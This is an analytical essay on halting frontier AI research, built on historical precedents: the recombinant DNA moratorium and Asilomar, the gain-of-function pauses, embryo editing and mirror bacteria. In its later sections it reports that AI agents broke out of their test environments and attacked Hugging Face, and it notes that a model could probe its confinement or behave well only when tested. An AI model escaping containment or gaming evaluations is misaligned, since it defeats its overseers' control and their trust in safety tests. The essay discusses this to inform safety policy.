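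Yudkowsky also doubts that the people closest to the work will know when the moment is near. Wilbur Wright said in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, but he and his brother flew two years later. In 1939, Enrico Fermi was 90 percent sure that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, and three years later he was running one. At a conference, Yudkowsky asked a panel of leading AI researchers, most of whom thought AGI was far off, to name the least impressive thing they were confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two offered tentative answers.

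The Wright and Fermi cases show that an expert's sincere opinion is an unreliable warning, though they are selective, since Simon's prediction erred in the other direction. The social part of the argument has good support too. Marginal Revolution's *When Can/Should We Pull the Plug?* discusses a 2022 post that urged leaders of the effective altruism movement to "pull the short-timelines fire alarm" after a week of striking research papers. Readers objected, and the author withdrew the post and apologised for being rash.

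By 2026, AI executives could warn about dangerous AI without much embarrassment. This is some evidence against Yudkowsky's prediction that the fear of looking foolish would last until very near the end, though he might reply that the end is near. As he predicted, people still disagree about what to do. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, Amodei called for pacing and Trump rejected a slowdown within days.

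The argument doesn't account for the fact that people install fire alarms, and respond to them partly because of drills at school. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay made this point and suggested that even a fairly arbitrary AI milestone could serve as an alarm if people had practised responding to it. A stopping rule would serve this purpose. If governments and companies agreed beforehand to halt at a certain test result, nobody would have to persuade them that the result was frightening when it came. They would still have to trust the alarm, and another commenter admitted that he normally ignores fire alarms in buildings.

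### Learning from the research that a halt would stop

In 1980, David Collingridge described a dilemma in the social control of technology. While a technology is new, people could easily control it, but they know too little about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are clear, control has become slow and expensive. Applied to AI, the dilemma suggests that a halt will always come too early or too late.

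*Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience* (2010) questions three assumptions in the dilemma, about timing, knowledge and power. The assumption about knowledge matters most for AI. Researchers can learn a lot from existing models, and a halt on more capable ones would not stop them. Amodei's objection that a halt in 2023 would have left little to study is weaker now that models are more capable.

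Studying a model that cannot escape may still not reveal how a more capable one would try to. *Social Control of Technological Risks* argues that the tension between knowledge and control goes deeper than Collingridge's version, which emphasises early and late stages of a technology's development, and cites other work that treats uncertainty as the central problem. Waiting does not guarantee that the evidence will become clear.

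Collingridge thought control was possible despite the dilemma. Genus and Stirling complain in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* that people who cite the dilemma often neglect his answer to it. He wanted society to favour decisions that are easy to reverse, take them in small steps, keep several options open and go on looking for mistakes. He distrusted projects with long lead times, large units, high capital costs and specialised infrastructure, because people find it hard to change course once they have paid for them. His examples included nuclear power and the space shuttle. The data centres that train frontier models have most of the same features.

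### Separating dangerous research from the rest

In *Human Compatible* (2019), Stuart Russell considered whether society should ban research on general-purpose AI and saw two obstacles. The technology's economic value would create enormous pressure to continue. A ban would also be hard to define, because progress came from ideas on whiteboards, and nobody knew in advance which equations to forbid. Researchers who made progress towards general-purpose AI were often working on something else, such as systems that play games or diagnose disease. Elsewhere, Russell described the breakthroughs that would lead to general-purpose AI as much harder to predict than the field's ordinary progress.

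This was a strong argument in 2019, but frontier AI now depends on vast numbers of specialised chips as well as ideas. A regulator can notice a training run costing hundreds of millions of dollars without understanding the mathematics behind it. The proposal by Scher and colleagues relies on this, and would prohibit anyone from keeping more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored facilities.

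Russell's argument still counts against a lasting ban. Better algorithms let developers get more ability from the same amount of computing, so a fixed limit on training weakens over time. Scher and colleagues therefore also want to restrict some research into algorithms. They call these restrictions narrow but expect they may have to expand. An improvement in training efficiency could come from somebody working on cheaper medical imaging. The regulator would then face the difficulty Russell described, because dangerous ideas, unlike dangerous training runs, are hard to separate from the rest.

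### Why an arbitrary line is hard to hold

So a threshold is possible, but it will be partly arbitrary, and this causes more trouble for AI than for driving. Nuclear engineers can list the ways a reactor might fail, estimate the probability of each and calculate the chance of a disaster, as the first large study of this kind did in 1975. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) explains that this method works poorly for frontier AI, because nobody can list and bound the failures of a system that people use for almost everything. An AI regulator who is asked to relax a limit would therefore have much less to defend it with than a nuclear regulator, who can produce the calculation behind it.

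A company that wants to train a model 10 percent above the limit can argue, probably correctly, that the extra 10 percent makes almost no difference. If the regulator agrees, the next company can make the same request from the new limit. The puzzle about heaps does little to weaken the case for having a limit, but lobbyists will use the same reasoning to attack one. A low limit is especially vulnerable because people can see the benefits it forbids but not the catastrophe it prevents.

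Scientific authority doesn't guarantee a correct threshold either. Genus and Stirling mention Robert Kehoe, the foremost expert on lead in the environment in the 1930s, whose findings resulted in a mistaken limit for safe exposure. AI has a similar problem today, since the companies that build frontier models hold much of the knowledge about them.

The economist Thomas Schelling observed that "no nuclear weapons" is a clearer limit than "only small ones", because allowing one exception leads to arguments about the next. For the same reason, a visible change in kind, such as AI systems taking over AI research, might be easier to defend as a stopping point than a numerical threshold. But even that change could happen gradually, and capability tests can miss abilities that a model already has.

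### Three conclusions from the same premises

A comment on Yudkowsky's essay helps explain why people use this argument to reach opposite conclusions. A player who rolls a 20-sided die until it lands on 1 should always expect to need 20 more rolls, even just before the roll that lands on 1. Suppose each safe roll earns $1. If landing on 1 costs less than $19, every roll is worth making, and if it costs more, none is. The odds and stakes are the same on every roll, so the player should either stop immediately or keep rolling until the die lands on 1.

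Yudkowsky and Soares want an immediate halt. If Anyone Builds It compares humanity to someone sprinting towards the edge of a cliff in the dark and fog, and concludes that people must act before they are certain. This follows if the fall is fatal and there is a serious chance that the edge is close, but it doesn't follow from ignorance about the distance alone. People were just as unsure in 2019, and a permanent halt then would have lost all the benefits of the models since, without preventing any known catastrophe. Yudkowsky and Soares could reasonably reply that surviving several steps doesn't make the next one safe.

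People who would never set a line start from the same ignorance. Hanson asks why anyone would design controls before knowing how systems fail, which suggests dealing with problems as they appear. But without a line, research will continue until a disaster is bad enough to force a halt. That may be acceptable if the disaster is something like a week of power cuts, but it is a terrible plan if the disaster could be extinction.

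The conclusion closest to Collingridge's own is to move forward in small steps and check at each one. This assumes that AI development is unlike the die because people learn from each step something about the next, as if the player could examine the die between rolls and stop if it looked worse. Whether this works depends on how large the steps are and how much the checks reveal. The rise from 30 to 62.7 percent on ARC-AGI-3 in six weeks suggests that the steps between frontier models can be large. Somebody also has to be willing to stop after a bad result, when stopping is expensive and the danger is still arguable. Marginal Revolution compares this with the start of a pandemic, when strong measures do the most good but seem absurd because more people are dying in car accidents than from the disease.

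Small steps also offer little protection if a single mistake cannot be undone. Collingridge thought society should avoid decisions it could not take incrementally. Training a model that might copy itself beyond anyone's control would be such a decision, so under his approach, society could proceed cautiously up to that point and should then halt.

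## How biologists halted and resumed recombinant DNA research

In July 1974, eleven prominent scientists asked colleagues worldwide to stop certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which researchers make by joining DNA from different organisms. The experiments had harmed nobody, and the scientists could not say how likely harm was. The halt lasted seven months, until safety rules replaced it. By 1981, most of those rules were gone.

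### The tumour virus experiment

Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, studied SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in some animals. His student Janet Mertz planned to join the virus's DNA to a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that bacteria copy along with their own, and put the result into the bacterium *E. coli*. The bacteria would copy the viral genes as they multiplied, giving her plenty to study. In June 1971, she described the plan at a summer course at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory. Robert Pollack, who taught the course, was alarmed because *E. coli* lives in the human gut. If bacteria carrying cancer genes escaped from the laboratory, they might spread from person to person.

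Pollack telephoned Berg and urged him to stop. Berg had some reason to think the experiment was safe. According to Time's *Doomsday*, he knew that many laboratory workers had handled SV40 without ill effects, and that early batches of polio vaccine had contained it without apparent harm. But nobody had any experience of gut bacteria carrying the virus's genes. Berg told Discover that he was annoyed at first, then decided he "couldn't know if the experiment we were doing was 100 percent safe". He called it off that winter.

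Berg's group stopped only one step of the work. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) recounts that the group joined SV40 DNA to a plasmid in a test tube in October 1971, but never put the product into living cells. In 1972, Mertz and a colleague found a much easier way to join DNA, using an enzyme called EcoRI that leaves the cut ends sticky. Mertz could have used this method to become the first person to clone a gene, but she destroyed her molecules in a steam steriliser instead.

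In January 1973, about 100 scientists discussed the hazards of tumour viruses at a first meeting at the Asilomar conference centre in California. Afterwards, Berg had his laboratory staff tested for antibodies to SV40, and the results indicated that all had been exposed. None were ill, but the tests suggested that ordinary laboratory practice, which for many biologists still included sucking liquids into pipettes by mouth, would not have contained a more dangerous organism.

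### The halt of July 1974

Berg's decision bound only his own laboratory. In March 1973, Stanley Cohen of Stanford and Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco, used EcoRI to join DNA from two plasmids that carried antibiotic resistance, and got *E. coli* to copy the combined DNA. Boyer announced this in June at the Gordon Conference on Nucleic Acids. Attendees voted to alert the National Academy of Sciences. The conference's chairs, Singer and Soll (1973), wrote to the Academy's president that the new methods might eventually produce viruses "with biological activity of unpredictable nature", and suggested a committee to study the problem.

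By October, Cohen and Boyer had worked with another of Berg's students, John Morrow, to put frog DNA into bacteria. Scientists began telephoning Berg for materials. *An Absolute Good?* (Distillations, 2025) quotes him saying that they would describe "some kind of horror experiment" without having thought about the danger. *Time* reported that some of them were planning the same tumour virus experiment he had given up.

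The academy put Berg in charge of its committee. On 26 July 1974, the journal *Science* published the committee's letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974), which asked scientists everywhere to defer two types of experiment:

1. Making plasmids that might give bacteria antibiotic resistance or the ability to produce toxins, if the strain did not already have it. This type also included plasmids with new combinations of resistance to medically useful antibiotics, unless those combinations already existed in nature.
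2. Joining DNA from cancer-causing or other animal viruses to plasmids, or to other DNA that copies itself.

The committee asked scientists to weigh carefully any plans to put ordinary animal DNA into bacteria, because many animal cells contain DNA sequences also found in some tumour viruses. It did not ask them to defer these experiments.

The letter had most of the parts of a stopping rule. The reason to stop was that bacteria might spread resistance, toxins or cancer. The trigger was the kind of DNA a researcher meant to join. Researchers would know this before starting, so nobody had to measure or forecast the danger. The halt would last until scientists had better evaluated the hazards or found adequate ways to stop the molecules spreading. The committee also called for an international meeting early the next year, so the halt would soon come up for review. It asked the National Institutes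 of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, to oversee experiments on the hazards and draw up guidelines.

The halt was voluntary, and nobody inspected laboratories to enforce it. Many scientists protested, yet the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* records that the moratorium was "universally observed". Grace (2015) agrees in *The Asilomar Conference* and lists the cooperation of funding bodies and the size of the field among the factors that seem to have mattered. The halt was also easy to accept because it was short and did not affect most of biology. But without inspections, the claim of universal compliance can only cover laboratories that worked openly.

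### What the Asilomar conference decided

About 140 scientists from 16 countries met at Asilomar in February 1975 to decide whether the halt should end. They struggled to agree. James Watson, who had signed the letter and already regretted it, complained that they couldn't measure the risks. On the last evening, lawyers frightened many of the scientists by explaining that they could be personally liable for an accident. The organisers wrote a proposal overnight, and nearly everyone accepted it the next morning, though Watson and Cohen voted against it.

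*Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) proposed replacing the halt with four levels of containment, matched to the estimated risk of each experiment. Minimal containment meant lab coats and no eating at the bench. Low containment added a ban on mouth pipetting, restricted access to the laboratory, and safety cabinets for work that might produce a fine spray. Moderate containment required gloves and air pressure that kept germs from drifting out of the room. High containment required air locks, showers and treatment of all waste.

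The conference also proposed biological containment. Researchers would breed bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory, so that an escape would be less dangerous. For moderate- or high-risk experiments, they had to use these bacteria as well as the physical precautions.

| Experiment | Letter of July 1974 | Conference of February 1975 |
|---|---|---|
| Cloning toxin genes | Defer, if new to the strain | Defer |
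| Adding antibiotic resistance to bacteria that cause human disease | Defer, if new to the strain | Moderate or high containment |
| Putting animal virus DNA into bacteria | Defer | Usually moderate containment and a weakened host |
| Putting unsorted mammal or bird DNA into bacteria | Weigh carefully | Moderate containment and a weakened host |
| Putting frog or insect DNA into bacteria | Weigh carefully | Low containment and the safest available host |
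| Cloning DNA from highly dangerous germs | Not named | Defer |
| Growing over 10 litres of bacteria able to make harmful products | Not named | Defer |

Mertz's original experiment could therefore go ahead, but only in a better laboratory and with a weakened host. The new rules for work with mammal DNA were stricter than the letter had been. Researchers were still developing the weakened hosts, so many of these experiments had to wait even though the halt was officially over.

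Berg and colleagues admitted that the first risk estimates would be "difficult and intuitive". They expected scientists to revise the levels up or down as evidence came in, and recommended annual meetings to do this. They also wanted research on basic questions, such as how long laboratory bacteria survive outside the lab.

### From strict rules to almost none

The day after the conference, an NIH committee adopted interim rules based on the conference's proposal. The NIH issued full guidelines on 23 June 1976 and made them a condition of its funding. Private companies did not have to follow them but generally did, according to Grace.

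Researchers did not always follow the guidelines. In 1977, a rumour spread that a Californian laboratory had broken them. A researcher in San Francisco, where scientists were racing to clone insulin, had used a plasmid that the NIH had approved but not yet certified. According to Yi, the researcher had misunderstood the difference between approval and certification. The breach harmed nobody, but it became known through gossip, which is a poor way to monitor dangerous research.

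The NIH relaxed its guidelines in 1978, especially for work with *E. coli*. By 1980 it was funding more than 1,000 recombinant DNA projects. In January 1980 it moved nearly all experiments to the lowest level of concern, and in 1981 it made the guidelines voluntary.

Part of the evidence for relaxing the rules was that nothing had gone wrong. In February 1978, Berg drafted a new letter, never published, saying that more than 250 studies had shown no sign of harm to people or the environment. That record made a high risk unlikely. If each study had carried a 1 percent chance of visible harm, the chance of seeing none in 250 studies would have been only 8 percent. But if the chance was one in 10,000, a clean record was almost certain, so the record could not rule out a small chance of something terrible. Researchers had also done much of the work under precautions, so the record was weaker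 evidence of what would happen without them.

Direct tests were better evidence. Volunteers swallowed K-12, the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli*, and it generally died out in their guts within days. At a 1977 workshop in Falmouth, Massachusetts, specialists in infectious disease concluded that adding foreign DNA would not make this strain capable of causing an epidemic. Malcolm Martin and Wallace Rowe of the NIH then tested a danger very close to the one Pollack had first feared. They put DNA from polyoma, a virus that infects mice easily and can give them tumours, into *E. coli* and fed the bacteria to mice. The mice did not become infected. The experiment covered only one virus in one kind of bacterium, but it was chosen to make any infection easy to detect.

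After the 1975 Asilomar conference, biologists also learned that DNA often moves between species in nature, which made the new combinations seem less alien.

### How the biologists knew when to stop

The biologists decided to halt without any measurement showing that it was time. In 1971, one laboratory stopped because Pollack, who did not work there, was worried about a specific experiment it wanted to do. The general halt came three years later, after the technique had become easy. Berg said that the method of Cohen and Boyer "made it possible for anybody to do anything". People acted because there was a plausible route to disaster and the work had suddenly become easier, and they could see both without knowing the size of the risk.

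The biologists knew very little about that risk. The 1974 letter described their concern as based on "potential rather than demonstrated risk", and they learned little more during the seven months of the halt. The halt gave them time to agree on precautions that made later research safer, and most of the evidence about the risk came from that research.

Later evidence did not show that the pause was needed. Grace concludes that the dangers appear to have been close to non-existent, and Watson called the moratorium "a silly emotional response". But a precaution can be sensible even if the danger turns out not to be real, as with fire insurance on a house that never burns down. Scientists still disagree about whether their predecessors should have known better. The pause was reasonable given how little anyone knew in 1974 and how little researchers lost by waiting seven months. It is harder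 to defend keeping strict rules for years while evidence of safety accumulated.

David Baltimore, one of the organisers, told Distillations that things would have been "a lot worse" without the pause. Since the biological danger was apparently tiny, any large benefit must have been mainly political. Berg thought scientists had won the public's trust by raising the alarm themselves. Even so, by 1978 members of Congress had introduced 16 bills to regulate the research, and Berg spent much of his time fighting such proposals.

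We also can't infer from the episode that the precautions would have worked against a real danger. Grace points out that the weakened bacteria proved hardier than their designers believed. She imagines dangerous organisms escaping once a month, and safety measures that halve the chance. The measures would prevent half the harm if the organisms caused stomach aches, but would delay the disaster by about a month if the first escape destroyed civilisation. She also doubts that scientists so keen to continue would have shut down the field just because they shared a sense of moderate danger.

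### Criticisms of Asilomar

Baltimore opened the conference by ruling out discussion of the genetic engineering of humans and military uses of the technique. He argued that political and ethical disputes could obscure the technical question of laboratory safety, which is a fair argument for a four-day meeting with a narrow purpose. The historian Sheldon Krimsky objected that the scientists also considered only experiments they wanted to do themselves, and ignored what companies might do with the technology. The organisers replied, in effect, that the experiments that were possible immediately already gave them enough to deal with.

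The organisers also chose who attended. They considered inviting Ethan Signer, a biologist at MIT, but he wanted to discuss eugenics and who should control research, and they left him out. Alex Capron, one of the lawyers who attended, told the scientists that they were not competent to weigh risks against benefits, because that was a decision for society.

Events in Cambridge, Massachusetts, soon gave some indication of what a broader group would have decided. In 1976, after Harvard University applied to build a containment laboratory, the city council imposed a three-month moratorium and appointed a review board of residents, including a nun and an engineer. The board heard more than 100 hours of testimony, and on its recommendations the city largely adopted the NIH guidelines as local law. This suggests that the scientists' safety rules were not grossly inadequate, although the board was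 judging guidelines that already existed. Scheffler (2025) argues that the events after Asilomar helped the biotechnology industry to operate instead of holding research back.

A more awkward criticism is that Stanford had a financial stake in the research resuming. Cohen reported his invention to the university's licensing office in June 1974, a month before he and Boyer signed the letter, and Stanford applied for a patent in November, during the halt. Berg learned of this shortly before the conference and feared that publicity would derail it. Cobb (2025) argues in *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will* that if the application had become known, self-regulation would have looked like a way to get rich quickly. Cohen said that he would not profit personally and that Stanford could use the patent to make companies follow the safety rules. He and Boyer had also signed a request that restricted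 their own work. But most people at the conference could not take Stanford's stake into account.

The halt did nothing about deliberate misuse. The Soviet Union had recently begun a secret biological weapons programme, and Cobb reports that members of its delegation at Asilomar were involved in it. In 1979, anthrax escaped from a Soviet weapons facility and killed 66 people, according to the Hoover Institution. Asilomar could hardly have prevented that, because anthrax occurs naturally and can be made into a weapon without recombinant DNA. One of the conference's working groups warned about military uses and recommended an international treaty against them. The Biological Weapons Convention, which the Soviet Union had signed, already banned such weapons but had no inspectors.

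## Later halts in biology, and how AI differs

Halts in biomedical research are rare. Influenza researchers paused some of their experiments in 2012, and *Scientists to Pause Research on Deadly Strain of Bird Flu* (Grady, 2012) reports only one earlier case in the United States, the recombinant DNA moratorium. Since 2012, scientists and governments have also tried to stop other virus research, the birth of children from edited embryos, and the creation of mirror-image bacteria. The bacteria are the only case in which anyone named a stopping point years before researchers could reach it.

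### Making viruses more transmissible

By 2011, the H5N1 strain of bird flu had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it, but it did not spread from person to person. Two laboratories, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, mutated the virus until it could travel through the air between ferrets, which researchers use to study how flu spreads among people. According to *COVID‐19 and the gain of function debates*, they hoped to learn which mutations health officials should watch for.

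In December 2011, the US government asked the journals *Science* and *Nature* to leave out details that would let others repeat the work, according to Scientific American's *Scientists Call for 60-Day Suspension of Mutant Flu Research* (2012). A month later, Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 colleagues announced a 60-day pause. According to Epstein's *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* (2025), the researchers would not do anything that led to H5N1 viruses spreading more easily among mammals, or experiment with the live strains that already spread between ferrets.

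The pause seems to have held, and the field's small size must have helped. Anthony Fauci, who then ran the NIH's infectious disease institute, expected most of the researchers to sign. "There aren't a lot of people who are doing that," he said, according to The Blaze's *Scientists put controversial research with deadly lab bred bird flu on hold* (2012).

The 60-day pause lasted a year. In October 2012, Fouchier, García-Sastre and Kawaoka argued in *The pause on avian H5N1 influenza virus transmission research should be ended* that some countries had met the conditions for safe work and others nearly had. Countries did not agree on the conditions. Fouchier and colleagues report that the Dutch government's advisers accepted an enhanced form of the second-highest containment level, while Canada required the highest. The signatories declared the pause over in January 2013.

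The pause came late for a precaution, because the dangerous viruses already existed. The people who decided when to end it also wanted to resume their work.

The next halt followed a series of accidents. In 2014, American government laboratories admitted that they had shipped live anthrax by mistake, found forgotten vials of smallpox virus and contaminated a mild flu virus with H5N1. None of these accidents involved a virus that researchers had made more dangerous, but they showed that even the best laboratories could fail to contain one. That October, the White House stopped funding certain gain-of-function experiments, which give an organism new or stronger properties. The pause covered work likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful, or more transmissible through the air, in mammals. Agency heads could exempt research that was urgently necessary for public health or national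 security.

Scientists disagreed about what should end the pause. One group wanted to curtail the creation of potential pandemic viruses until there was a "quantitative, objective and credible" assessment of the risks and benefits. Another group, which included Fouchier and Kawaoka, replied that such assessments are hard to get right because the results of the research are often unexpected. A contractor delivered a long risk-benefit analysis in April 2016, but the pause lasted until December 2017, when the US health department adopted a procedure for reviewing proposals one at a time. The government resumed funding because it now had a way to decide on each experiment, though scientists still disagreed about how dangerous the experiments were.

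The reviewers' criteria went back to a 2013 framework for H5N1. Epstein thinks the most important one was that the virus being studied could plausibly arise in nature. If it could not, the research would protect nobody, because the only likely source of an outbreak would be the research itself. He criticises a 2024 policy for dropping this requirement.

In May 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to suspend funding for "dangerous" gain-of-function research. On 20 July 2026, the United States Government (2026) banned federal funding for research that aims at any of seven outcomes, or has a substantial risk of producing one, if the consequences for society could be serious. The outcomes include making a germ more transmissible, helping it resist treatment and recreating an extinct one. A scientist whose funded work unexpectedly seems to meet this definition must halt the work immediately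 and report it within 24 hours. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its federal life sciences funding for up to five years.

This is much closer to a full stopping rule than the 2012 pause was, but scientists complain that its trigger is vague. Earlier policies listed particular organisms, while the new one covers all organisms and relies on what experts would expect to happen. Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese account of the dispute, quotes the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long wanted stricter oversight and thinks the policy could turn out too loose or too strict. About half of the 40 projects the government suspended in 2025 concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reports that the American Society for Microbiology wants the government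 to invest in safe facilities instead of prohibiting research that helps to detect and treat disease.

The ban does not apply to laboratories that take no federal money. The 2025 suspension remains in force until agencies issue detailed guidance and set up a review body. The policy gives the agencies 120 days to issue the guidance in one passage and 180 in another, so the deadline either passed in mid-November 2026 or falls in mid-January 2027.

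### Editing human embryos

A child born from a gene-edited embryo can pass the changes on to later generations. In 2015, Chinese researchers used the gene-editing tool CRISPR on 86 human embryos. Only four came out as intended, and most showed signs of unintended changes, according to Antarctica Journal's *Gene editing*.

*Getting democracy wrong* (Blue and Hogan, 2024) recounts that Paul Berg, who had led the recombinant DNA halt, helped organise an Asilomar-style meeting on editing human embryos in 2015. That December, an international summit in Washington declared that it would be irresponsible to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo until researchers had resolved the safety problems and society broadly agreed that the use was appropriate. The summit said laboratory research on embryos could continue. The start of a pregnancy was an easy limit to recognise, but the summit could not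 enforce it and appointed nobody to judge when the two conditions were met.

In November 2018, the Chinese researcher He Jiankui revealed that two girls had been born from embryos he had edited to resist HIV. Scientists condemned the work, and a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. One determined researcher was able to break the halt, and the rest of the world found out after the births.

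The demands then became more formal. In March 2019, 18 scientists and ethicists, including Berg, called in *Nature* for countries to adopt a moratorium of perhaps five years on births from edited embryos. In May 2025, three organisations representing gene-therapy researchers and companies asked for a ten-year moratorium. In October 2026, the bioethicists Lainie Friedman Ross and Emily Packard Dawson went further and argued for standards backed by credible international oversight, according to *Rochester bioethicist urges rules before heritable gene editing advances* (2026).

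About 70 countries have laws against heritable genome editing, according to Hunt's *New breakthroughs may bring us closer to gene-edited babies* (2026). Some governments are still working out their positions. South Africa's research ethics council withdrew a section on heritable editing from its guidelines in 2025 after protests, and began a wider consultation in October 2026 (Wits University, *South Africa weighs the science and ethics of heritable genome editing*, 2026).

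Meanwhile, the technical case for the halt is getting weaker. CRISPR cuts both strands of the DNA, which can destroy large pieces of it. Base editing changes a single letter instead, and Hunt reports that two new studies have used it on human embryos with unprecedented precision. Large obstacles remain, but if researchers solve the safety problems, the halt will have to rest on the second condition, broad agreement in society, and nobody has said how to tell when that has been reached.

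### Mirror bacteria

Many of the molecules in living things can exist in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right glove. Natural proteins consist almost entirely of left-handed building blocks, while the sugars in DNA are right-handed. Scientists can make some of the mirror-image versions in the laboratory. A mirror bacterium would be a whole living cell built from such molecules.

Such a cell might be extremely dangerous because immune systems recognise germs largely by the shape of their molecules. A mirror bacterium could get past the defences of people, animals and plants, and the viruses and predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check might not be able to attack it. It would find less food it could digest, but The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* notes that engineers could adapt it to live on common nutrients.

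On 12 December 2024, 38 scientists called in *Science* for a halt to the creation of mirror bacteria. The group included two Nobel laureates and published a 299-page technical report to support its case, according to Noema's *The Doomsday Organism*. They estimated that the ability to make such a cell was "at least a decade away". Several of them had once hoped to make one but changed their minds after working through the risks, according to The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*. They did not believe anyone was still trying to make one.

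International bodies took up the warning quickly. ECOticias reports that a conference at the Institut Pasteur in Paris discussed the danger in June 2025, that UNESCO's bioethics committee has recommended a precautionary global moratorium, and that two funders, Renaissance Philanthropy and the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation, have ruled out paying for attempts to make mirror life. *Scientists warn about synthetic bacteria that could threaten life* (ECOticias, 2026) reports that the World Health Organization warned in February 2026 that mirror life could plausibly cause catastrophic harm. In March 2026, the UN's scientific advisory board found that the ability to make mirror life was growing, since laboratories had already built several of the basic parts, including mirror enzymes, according to BBC Science Focus.

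The strongest step so far is a footnote in the American policy of July 2026, which lists the creation of mirror organisms as an example of the policy's first banned outcome, so federal money cannot pay for it. But no government has passed a law against the research, Huxiu reports, and scientists disagree about whether to ban it at this stage. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) suggests building up to regulation through an international code of conduct and voluntary commitments by scientists and funders. The research organisation RAND wants a strategy to ensure that nobody anywhere creates mirror life, according to kz24.news' *Опасность зеркальной жизни*. RAND argues that once the first viable cell exists, it may be too late to learn from mistakes.

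The danger is still uncertain because nobody has observed a mirror organism. British government advisers have pointed out that a mirror bacterium might evade immune systems but also be less able to infect ordinary cells. The case for stopping is still strong, because the possible harm is enormous and halting gives up very little. Mirror molecules may make useful drugs because the body breaks them down slowly, but making them does not require a living mirror cell. Mirror bacteria also fail Epstein's test. They are very unlikely to arise in nature, so studying them would protect people only from mirror bacteria that someone else had made.

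This is good evidence that people can identify a stopping point in advance. The scientists used what they already knew about immunity and ecology to work out how a disaster could happen, and set a limit that everyone can understand. They have found it harder to agree on an earlier limit. A ban on only the finished cell would let laboratories develop all its parts, which someone could then assemble quickly. A ban on the parts would give a larger safety margin but could block useful medicines. The meetings since 2025 have returned to this problem without resolving it.

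The mirror case also provides little evidence about whether a halt would hold under pressure. No one can yet build a mirror cell, so promising not to is easy, and no laboratory has had to give up one that it was about to complete.

### How AI compares with biology

The differences between the fields mostly make a halt on frontier AI harder, though some of them cut both ways:

| Feature | Biology | AI | Effect on an AI halt |
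|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the dangerous step is a distinct experiment | Usually: researchers know which organism they plan to change, and how | Rarely: one training run produces many abilities, some of them unplanned | Harder |
| Size and spread of the field | 39 people signed the H5N1 pause, but gene editing is now common | A few companies train frontier models, with others close behind | Neither |
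| Commercial stakes | Small when most of the halts began | Already enormous | Harder |
| Control through funders | Strong, because governments pay for much of the work | Weak, because private investors pay | Harder |
| Physical materials that authorities can track | DNA orders and samples, which are small and often cheap | Large numbers of specialised chips, though a finished model is easy to copy | Easier before training, harder afterwards |
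| Ability to contain a failure | Good but imperfect, and an escaped germ can spread by itself | Doubtful: AI agents have already broken out of tests | Neither for starting a halt, harder for ending one |
| Whether the research object can act on its own | Germs multiply and evolve but cannot plan | AI agents can look for ways around a restriction | Harder |

AI's lack of a distinct dangerous experiment may be the hardest of these differences to deal with. A virologist who wants to make H5N1 spread between ferrets has to say so in a grant application, and a reviewer can refuse it. An AI developer may only want a model that writes better software, but the same training can make the model better at breaking into computers. A halt on AI therefore has to cover a lot of harmless training, or else wait for tests on a model that already exists. Biology has a milder form of this problem, as the complaints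 about the 2026 policy show. Once the government replaced its list of organisms with a general description of bad outcomes, researchers could no longer easily tell which experiments the policy covered.

The number of people who could break a halt matters most when one breach is enough to cause the harm. If each laboratory able to do the forbidden work has a 1 percent chance of doing it in a given year, the chance of at least one breach that year is about 5 percent with five laboratories and 63 percent with 100. Few laboratories can do frontier AI research, roughly as with flu research in 2012, which makes a halt easier to keep. But cheaper training could soon put the work within reach of many, as embryo editing was when He Jiankui acted. His breach put a few children at risk, whereas a mirror bacterium or an AI system beyond human control could put everyone at risk.

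Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* argues that commercial rivals rarely restrain themselves, though scientific rivals may be able to. It cites Boeing, which hid the limitations of its 737 Max while trying to catch up with Airbus. Anthropic and OpenAI are competing for market dominance before share listings that could raise tens or hundreds of billions of dollars. Biologists had financial interests too, and Stanford applied for a patent during the 1974 recombinant DNA halt. But when that halt began, there was hardly a biotechnology industry to lose money.

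The 2014 pause was simple to impose because the experiments were publicly funded, so the White House could refuse to pay for them without a new law from Congress. It cannot stop an AI company that raises its own capital in this way. The American government says that even in biology it needs further legislation to stop all dangerous gain-of-function research, including privately funded work.

Materials are easier to control in AI than in biology, at least before a model exists, and this is AI's only clear advantage. Biologists increasingly rely on screening orders for synthetic DNA, and Homeland Security News Wire's *A Startup Wants to Fight AI Bioweapons with AI* notes new American rules on such orders in November 2026. But a small sample of a living organism can grow into a large one. Frontier training needs many chips, which can't be grown from a small supply and can't easily be hidden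 in such numbers.

The recombinant DNA halt was short because biologists could replace it with containment. AI developers test their agents in isolated computer environments, which are supposed to contain them in the same way. OpenAI's agents escaped theirs when they attacked Hugging Face. Such failures strengthen the case for a halt, but they also leave developers without safe conditions for resuming research.

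An AI agent can also respond to the precautions themselves. The weakened *E. coli* of the 1970s proved hardier than expected, but it had no strategy for surviving. A capable model could search for flaws in its confinement or behave well only when it detects that it is being tested. A hundred past successes are therefore less reassuring for a safety measure used on a model that learns than for one used on bacteria.

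### Whether Asilomar is a model for AI

People who want AI researchers to follow the biologists' example have a reasonable case. The biologists acted before any accident, and within months they had precautions to replace the halt. The resulting rules, the NIH's recombinant DNA guidelines, had lasted nearly 50 years when the NIH (2026) proposed this August to replace them with a policy that covers all biological hazards.

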